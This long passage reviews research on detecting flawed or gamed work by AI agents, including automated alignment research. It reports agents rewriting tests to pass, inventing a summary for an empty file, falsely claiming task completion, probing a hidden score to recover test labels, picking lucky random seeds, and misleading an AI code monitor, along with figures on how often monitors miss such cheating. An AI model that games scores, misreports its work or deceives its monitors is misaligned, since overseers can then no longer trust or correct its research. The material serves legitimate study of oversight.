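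Later criticism has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF caused all this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model trained on the reading task had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut each story off after about 482 tokens (word fragments), although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

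Chandna and colleagues then fixed the training for one of the reading settings by using a newer model, giving the full story to both the model and the reward model, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

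The original team stands by its interpretation. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, members say that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism does not undermine its measurements. Reviewers accepted many more wrong outputs after RLHF than before. Even before RLHF they accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs, a figure the disputed training could not have affected. But the study no longer supports the inference that a normal RLHF process would produce an effect this large. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained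 on user feedback.

The faults in the training may even make the experiment more relevant to hard-to-check work. The model usually could not find the answer, the judge could not check it, and the model learned to argue persuasively. Someone who trains an agent by rewarding convincing conceptual arguments is in a similar position to that judge. The comparison is loose, because an agent doing alignment research can often earn approval with honest work. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

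*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace. Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, became more harmful after RLHF. A reviewer who checks each statement separately would not catch it.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found this method almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model they had deliberately trained to write it. On the RLHF models, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on misbehaviour planted by researchers may therefore fail on misbehaviour that emerges from training.

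### Tasks where any success is false

Shortening the stories accidentally left a model with questions it could not answer. Other researchers deliberately set impossible tasks, because any claim to have completed one must be false.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test counts 7 as not prime. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any program that passes has therefore broken the instructions, which can be established without interpreting the code. The benchmark contains 103 contest problems and 349 repair tasks from real software. Each comes in two versions, one with a wrong expected answer and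 one with two tests that contradict each other.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with a wrong expected answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with a wrong expected answer. Small changes in the set-up made a large difference:

- On contest problems with contradictory tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.
- On repair tasks with contradictory tests, letting the agent quit and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
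- Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks.

To measure detection, the team collected transcripts of successful gaming and asked two AI monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, to identify the cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on the contest problems. On the repair tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. At those rates, a monitor would miss between 830 and 1,375 of the 2,371 gamed transcripts from the repair tasks.

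The repair tasks involve many files, and agents can give more plausible reasons for what they did. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database program from relying on outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name. The model wrote code that preferred the outdated name and said this preserved compatibility with older software. The monitor accepted the explanation, even though the code did the opposite of what the task required. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

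The monitor had the information it needed to reject that excuse but accepted it anyway. The team seems to have expected a similar problem when it used an AI model to sort the known cases by type of cheating. It told the model in advance that every transcript showed cheating, so that the model would be less likely to treat some as legitimate. Reviewers of real research are not told in advance that the work they are checking involves cheating.

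*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* includes an impossible task that doesn't involve writing programs. In a data-entry job, an agent has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file. The agent knows that a program will check only whether every answer is present and in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the checking program and invented a summary for the missing article. A person who saw only the finished summaries would have had no reason to suspect that one.

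AI companies run similar tests on their own models. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lies about having completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. The figures are not comparable, because Anthropic measured attempts to cheat and OpenAI measured false reports. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The evidence from *ImpossibleBench* is more mixed, since agents were more likely to game the impossible version of a task when the original was easy.

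Agents also give misleading reports outside tests. Rogero describes an analysis in which the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found high rates of agents lying about their success.

### AI-written papers with and without the records

A finished research paper is closer to what someone overseeing automated alignment research would have to judge. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a machine-learning project from the first idea to the written paper. The researchers invented a task in which a hidden rule sorts strings of coloured shapes into two groups. Because the task was new, the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

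In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method could score no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 ran 20 projects and reported 100% accuracy in three and 97% in a fourth. It had not looked at the test answers. In these projects it had often worked on part of the data or on new data it had created, and the finished papers did not always mention this. The researchers knew that the scores were impossible because they had set the limit themselves.

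Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to take forward. The researchers gave each system five candidate results, ranked from best to worst, then swapped the test scores so that the weakest candidate appeared to have the best one. The swap should have changed nothing, because good practice is to choose without looking at the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the weakest candidate before the swap, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Readers could not detect this from a paper that presents only the winning result, just as they could not detect the eleven failed attempts left out of the imagined study of honesty.

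Luo and colleagues then measured how well a reviewer could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they inserted it by hand, editing the code and logs to match. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects first from their papers alone and then with the code and logs as well. Both times, the researchers told the auditor which flaw to look for and gave it rules for recognising it.

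| Flaw | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with code and logs | False alarms from the paper alone | False alarms with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

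The auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about what guessing would achieve. Knowing what to look for helped little when the evidence was not in the paper. With the code and logs, the auditor was right 74% of the time.

The practical effect depends on how common the flaws are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed and a journal accepts every paper that the auditor does not flag. If the auditor saw only the papers, the journal would accept about 552, of which 106 (19%) would be flawed, barely below the 20% among all 1,000. If the auditor also saw the code and logs, the share would fall to about 7%, but it would wrongly flag 240 sound papers, and someone would have to separate those from the 157 it flagged correctly.

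False alarms were a bigger problem in a follow-up on work that nobody had altered. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, started with 188 research projects that AI agents had produced and published with their code. They excluded 92, mostly because data or model files were unavailable. Three of the researchers checked by hand whether each of the other 96 reports matched its code, using AI models to suggest possible problems, and found that 28 did not. The most common problems were methods that differed from their descriptions and test data that leaked into training.

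When Shen and colleagues adapted Luo's auditor to this task, it caught all 28. However, its overall accuracy was only 31%, which means it flagged 94 of the 96 projects, so its flags were almost useless to a reviewer. Their own system, ReAgent, lists the claims in a report, finds the code for each and runs the experiments where it can. It caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Both systems used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement came from how ReAgent directed the model's attention and what evidence it collected.

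In eight of the projects, the code reproduced the reported numbers, but the report misdescribed how the agent had obtained them. One report credited a technique with improving estimates of a treatment's effects, but the code used a different technique. Someone who only reran the experiment would have confirmed the result. ReAgent found seven of the eight by comparing the description with the code.

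This matters for alignment research because the explanation for a result is often more important than the reported number. For instance, a safety team may want to know why a training method reduced deception before relying on it for a more capable model. Rerunning the experiment will not reveal a mistake in the explanation.

### How far the results carry over

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, because the experimenters need those answers to score the reviewers' verdicts. This excludes conceptual alignment research. The detection rates above are therefore not estimates for alignment research, where the true rates could be higher or lower.

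The reviewers' error rates in these experiments could be higher than those in alignment research, because Wen's reviewers had only three minutes per answer and Luo's auditor was a small model that made a single judgement. A safety team could spend weeks on an important result, consult specialists and ask for new experiments. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the reviewers' skill, so their study can't show how much more of either would help. Ordinary competence was not enough, since the Python programmers accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

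Detection rates could be lower in alignment research, because more evidence could expose every mistake the reviewers in these studies were looking for. Readers without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and the code showed what the AI-written papers had left out. But even more time and complete logs may not settle whether a training method will keep working on far more capable models. Shen and colleagues note a related limit of their system, which can confirm that a report matches its code even when the research rests on flawed assumptions.

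Comparisons within a single experiment carry over to alignment research better than the rates do. Luo's auditor did much better with code and logs than without them, and there is little reason to expect the opposite for alignment experiments that leave similar records. Interpretability claims and safety evaluations both rely partly on such records.

The evidence that training makes the remaining errors harder to find is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained on human approval will make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the ones reviewers notice. Wen found this pattern in an experiment, but the training set-up had serious faults.

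As in these experiments, measuring the detection rate of better-designed reviews would require an answer key. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes paying independent researchers to confirm or refute individual claims in published papers. The proposal would leave many conceptual contributions to expert judgement because no test could settle them soon. Those contributions would have no answer key, so nobody could measure the experts' detection rate on them.

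## AI agents doing alignment research that has a score

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems with checkable answers and received a score for each method they tried. Agents gamed the score in both. This is the most direct evidence that gaming carries over from programming tasks to alignment research, but it comes only from the part of the field where success can be measured.

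### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes. Researchers use those labels to train a stronger model, which they hope will draw on what it already knows and outperform the weak model instead of copying its mistakes.

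The researchers have the correct labels but withhold them during training, so they can measure how well a method works. They compare the accuracy of the teacher, the accuracy of the student and a ceiling, which is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has gained 4.6 of the 20 available points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of zero means the student does as well as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

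Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned a PGR. They shared findings on a forum and otherwise decided for themselves what to try.

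Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high an estimate of how well the method works in general. The agents could check their scores without limit, so the test set in effect became a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers use validation sets to choose between methods, and a method chosen for its score on one set of questions tends to do somewhat worse on new ones.

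The team therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the top method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers also tested one of the high-scoring ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only one simple method. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

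### How the agents gamed the weak-to-strong task

Wen and colleagues had worked to make the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for example, where models had to judge whether a program was correct, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty. A model could not score well just by assuming that programs for hard problems were wrong. The agents still found four kinds of exploit:

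- They found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, agents worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which groups were more often correct.
- They trained the same method many times with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
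- They worked out the hidden test labels by changing their predictions and watching the score.
- They wrote tests for the programs in the coding task and ran them, which revealed the correct labels without any help from the teacher or the student.

The researchers had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but neither of its accounts describes how the team first noticed them.

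When a question has only two possible answers, an agent can work out the label by changing its answer, leaving the rest alone and resubmitting. The PGR rises if the new answer is correct and falls if the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions on which their predictions were least certain. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. Correcting one prediction then raises the student's accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005, so five labels would add at most 0.025 to the PGR. But an agent with unlimited submissions could go on to recover the whole answer key.

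Choosing a lucky seed works without learning any labels. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Training with a different seed produces a slightly different model, and so a slightly different score. Suppose a method's average PGR is 0.50 and its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. About one score in 100 will lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an agent tries 100 seeds, its best score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

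0.50 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.625

The agent can now report a PGR of 0.625, although its method is no better than before. Trying 10 seeds would typically raise its score by about 1.5 standard deviations, and trying 1,000 by about 3.2. Some of the gain may be real, because one seed can produce a better model than another. But any part that comes from luck on the test questions will disappear on new ones. In an extreme case, an agent picked the model with the best seed, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

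Limiting submissions was effective against this gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and gamed the task in the same ways.

Out-of-distribution tests, which use examples that differ from the training data, did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. The team used problems from a well-known competition for mathematics and problems harder than those in training for coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on both, probably because the new examples had the same patterns. If the most common answer to an easy problem is usually right, it may be right for many harder problems too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which is how they found that one of the two methods failed on coding.

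Running the programs is a borderline case of gaming. It defeated the purpose of this experiment, because the researchers wanted methods for cases where nobody can look up or compute the answer. But someone who only wanted to know whether a program worked would be glad if an agent tested it. The score and the labels are both correct, so a reviewer has to know the experiment's purpose to see the problem.

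### Ten alignment failures and a set of hidden tests

Chen and colleagues designed the August experiment to be harder to game. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including reward hacking. They did so partly because Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open model to misbehave less. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

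The agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks per failure. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the new model closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

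Several safeguards protected the score:

- The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions.
- Another benchmark for each failure remained hidden, in files that the agents' user account could not open.
- Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons it might work. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not invent a new explanation once it saw the result.
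- One AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Another rejected methods whose code did not match the paper.
- A check on general ability disqualified models that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The frozen papers address the misdescribed methods that Shen and colleagues found in AI-written research. They also record unsuccessful methods, and the leaderboard listed every scored method, so an agent could not hide its failed attempts.

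The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150, as in the example of the lucky seeds. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the best score would typically have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The methods did differ in quality, so the bias is probably smaller.

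The hidden benchmarks avoid this bias because they played no part in choosing the method at the top of each leaderboard. For all ten failures, that method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The team then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so a separate test was needed to check that choice. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison.

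The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

### What the ability and refusal checks caught

The check on general ability shows how a test can miss a real loss of ability. After training with the winning methods, all ten models scored lower on IFEval, a benchmark of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every model still passed, because each drop was within the margin of error and only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points would have failed the check. But a drop in all ten models is hard to attribute to chance. The earlier version of Anthropic's report says that the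 methods preserved general capability, while the revised version says that they "largely" did.

There's no sign that the agents deliberately traded away this ability. The loss was a side effect, and the test was too imprecise to rule it out. A similar loss in an area without a benchmark would not have been measured at all.

In a follow-up experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and Petri scored the results. The highest-scoring submission got 48 on a scale where 100 means closing the whole gap, but the team rejected it because the model had become measurably more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the check on refusals.

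Chen and colleagues added this check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. Without the check, the apparent winner would have more than doubled the legitimate score. By contrast, nobody had foreseen the exploits in the April experiment.

The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is the closest to how a company might use such agents, but the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer the independent test it had been for the smaller models.

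### The 39 cases of cheating

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full transcripts, including their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each section from 1 (entirely legitimate) to 5 (the agent carried out a cheat). A rating of 4 or higher counted, even if the attempt failed or the agent abandoned it. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged transcripts in full.

Chen and colleagues counted 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating, so the category counts add up to more than 39.

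| What the agent did | Cases | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
| Created training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a banned plan | 8 | 21% |

The agents were often explicit about what they were doing. One wrote that its repeated submissions were "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others planned how to describe their training data so that the reviewer would think it was generic, not a copy of a benchmark.

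None of the 39 became a reported result. The team excluded the cases it confirmed, and most would not have won anyway. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, not an attempt to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer. A lucky repeat also does limited harm, because it exaggerates how well a method works but does not make a useless method look good.

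The 2.4% cannot be compared directly with the rates METR found for o3. Chen's agents had explicit rules and knew that a monitor would read their code before they could train anything. They also never saw the test questions, whereas o3 could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench. The April experiment had fewer barriers, but Wen and colleagues give no overall rate of gaming for it.

### How much the monitor may have missed

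Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models find cheating in long research transcripts. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts from 13 machine-learning research tasks, including one based on Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Half of the transcripts are more than a million characters long. The typical transcript has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a cheat. The models had to identify the exact commands used to cheat.

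Claude Opus 4.8 found 55% of the cheating commands on average, and 59% of the commands it flagged were actually cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73%. If Chen's monitor had also caught only 55% of cases, the true number would have been about 71, or 4.4% of the methods, instead of 39.

The true figure could easily be lower or higher. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that a transcript contains cheating, and Chen's monitor read each transcript in sections before summarising it, which may have helped. In 128 of the HackBench transcripts, an AI model had inserted a cheat into honest work, which may be harder to find than a cheat that an agent openly plans in its reasoning.

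The other 41 transcripts contained natural cheating, but Li and colleagues used an AI model to find candidates for them. Any cheating the model overlooked was left out of the benchmark, so the scores could be too favourable for natural cases. Monitoring may also be harder because gaming often appears late. In 57 transcripts that Huang and colleagues examined, gaming typically first became visible 71% of the way through. A monitor or person who reads only the beginning would miss most of the gaming.

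Experienced people can miss gaming even when they have both a score and complete logs. The research organisation Arcadia Impact describes several runs with teams of Claude agents in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In one, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts without making it less coherent. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries so that one might score well by chance. The researcher in charge knew the task well but still thought that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work.

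Arcadia found this by copying the agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy about its goal. The copy openly said that it was collecting lucky scores because the competition counted only its best one. The gaming seems to have done little harm to the run. Arcadia cautions that an agent could lie when questioned this way, and suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

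### When an AI judge provides the score

In another run, Arcadia gave its agents a task much closer to conceptual research. They had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. Such a post has no answer key, so AI judges scored it.

The agents soon noticed that the judges were inconsistent, having given the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same post to try for a better score, and after about 150 submissions the text had barely changed. When the researchers told them to try something new, they made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. A repeat of the run with a different Claude model had much the same result.

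This is only one task, and an unusual one. The researchers had fixed the conclusion in advance, which Arcadia thinks may have led the agents to infer that misrepresentation was acceptable. The researchers had also told the agents to maximise the score, which conflicted with their later requests for better research. Still, the run shows that agents can game a judge's score on a task with no single correct answer if the judge's verdicts vary and the agents can ask again.

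The gaming was easy to see because the agents submitted identical text. An agent that kept rewriting its argument until a judge approved it would leave a record that looked much more like ordinary revision. The final draft might suit that judge better without being a better argument.

### Whether scored research could unlock the rest

Wen and colleagues think that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures. Agents can easily try many ideas, so people should focus on finding measures that agents can optimise without gaming. The August experiment fits this division of labour, since most of its protection against gaming came from people's choices about what to test, what to hide and which side effects to check.

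But the design of a measure can itself be hard to check. For example, someone has to judge whether a deception benchmark captures the kind of deception that would matter in a more capable model. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

Anthropic's more ambitious hope is that progress on weak-to-strong supervision, which has a score, could help with problems that have no score. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train AI systems to evaluate "fuzzier" research that people find hard to judge.

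This plan depends on whether the methods transfer to tasks without an answer key. Researchers could not calculate the PGR on those tasks to check that the student had outperformed its teacher, so they would have to rely on the method's record on tasks that do have answers. So far that record is mixed, even for the best method. Success on dozens of varied tasks would make the plan more convincing, although the hard-to-check tasks might still differ from all of them in some important way.

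Anthropic's researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that its results do not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It also expects that agents may eventually produce ideas that are very hard for people to verify. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not apply to open-ended research, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its results.

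### What would have been visible without the answers

If the same agents had produced the same work without correct labels or hidden tests, as in hard-to-check research, two of the April exploits could not have happened in the same form. Without labels there is no PGR, so an agent could not use it to recover the answers or choose the luckiest seed. It could still search for the version of its work that a judge rated highest, as Arcadia's agents did.

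In the other cases, a reviewer with complete logs could still notice much of what the agents did, but would find it harder to tell what difference it made.

| Case | What the logs would still show | What would be harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most common mathematics answer | A method that ignores the teacher | Whether the answers are right, and whether the trick works on other data |
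| Grouping programs by the AI model that wrote them | A step in the code that sorts programs into groups | Whether the groups reflect the quality of the programs or only their source |
| Running programs to obtain labels | The tests the agent wrote and ran | Very little, if the reviewer knows the purpose of the experiment |
| Repeating an unchanged method | Identical code and the agent's stated reason | Whether the favoured result was better or just lucky |
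| Copying a benchmark's format | The training data and the agent's plan | Whether the model improved beyond that format |
| Making a model refuse more | Refusals, if someone tries harmless requests | How much of the apparent safety comes from refusing |

Sorting the programs would probably be the easiest to overlook. An agent could truthfully describe it as using similarities between programs to estimate which labels are reliable, which sounds like sensible research. The team needed correct labels to learn that some groups contained more correct programs than others. A dataset with different authors would show whether the method depended on that pattern.

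The August cases support a more optimistic view. The monitor found all 39 by reading the agents' reasoning and actions, so it could have found many of them without a hidden test. The team needed the scores mainly to show that the cheating had not affected its conclusions.

However, the monitor also had clear rules to apply. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data, repeat a run for a luckier score or misdescribe a method to the reviewer. Such rules are harder to write for a conceptual argument. An agent might draft six arguments and submit the most persuasive one, as careful human authors also do. A full record of the drafts would not show whether it chose the best argument or the one most likely to win approval.

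## AI agents making interpretability claims

Interpretability claims are easier to check than conceptual arguments because researchers can experiment on the model a claim describes. But these experiments check a claim only partially, and agents doing interpretability research have sometimes skipped them or reported experiments they never ran.

### How to test a claim about a model's internals

An interpretability claim states that a certain part of a neural network does a certain job. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced this behaviour to a circuit, a group of components that perform a task together. The components here are attention heads, which move information between words. According to the published account, a few of these heads, called "name movers",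 copy the correct name from earlier in the sentence to the end.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to test such a claim, called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a second sentence, records the output of one component and inserts it into a run on the first sentence. Suppose Mary gives the drink in the second sentence, so the correct answer is John. If a head copies the correct name, inserting its output should push the model's answer from Mary towards John. A related test, ablation, removes the head's output, which should make the model less likely to answer Mary.

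The choice of sentences determines whether the test can rule out another explanation, that the head simply copies the first name it finds. If the second sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the first name is still Mary, so a head that copies the first name would have the same output as before and the patch would change nothing. If the researcher instead swaps the names throughout, the second sentence becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and John is both the first name and the correct answer. Both explanations then predict a shift towards John, so the test cannot distinguish them.

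Results can also be ambiguous because removing a head may leave the answer unchanged if backup heads take over, and a head that copies names in these sentences may do something else in other text. Even so, a researcher can derive testable predictions from the claim, which is hard to do with most conceptual arguments about alignment. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls this kind of work a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power. Tan thinks the bottleneck has moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce.

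### Why matching a published explanation can mislead

One way to evaluate an interpretability agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 analyze six circuits that researchers had already explained in papers. The agent studied one component at a time, proposing hypotheses and running its own experiments, including activation patching. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. GPT-5 then judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

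The agent looked competitive with the experts, though it did not consistently match them. It did no better than a simpler system that wrote its explanations in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

The team then asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the exact heads and their jobs, which it had evidently memorised from the literature. This would have been easy to overlook because, during the analysis, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, had mostly used its own wording, and had got some components wrong. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

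To test whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the team mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain Claude's performance. But accuracy could have held up until then either because Claude was relying partly on memory or because it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

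The published explanations may also be wrong. In one paper, researchers had labelled a head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent would have scored a point for repeating the label and might have lost one for accurately reporting the head's behaviour.

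Haklay and colleagues proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's behaviour. They used this to score how well an agent had sorted heads into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The check covers only the grouping, so an agent could put all the name movers together and still describe their shared job incorrectly.

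### Explanations without a causal test

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small models that few people had studied. Earlier researchers had trained each model to carry out a known program, such as calculating what fraction of the letters so far are "x". This provided the ground truth for 163 components.

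The HyVE system requires an agent to observe a component, propose a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent can propose another, up to three in total. Using whichever model scored best on each measure, HyVE put 79% of components in the right functional category and described 83% of the overall tasks correctly.

The agents were weakest at testing their hypotheses. For a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three strongest models averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, from 1.71 for GPT-5.4 to 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 made the best plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude.

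Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. HyVE was better at explaining individual components, but a reader could not have told from the accuracy of the task descriptions that about half of Claude Code's explanations had not been causally tested.

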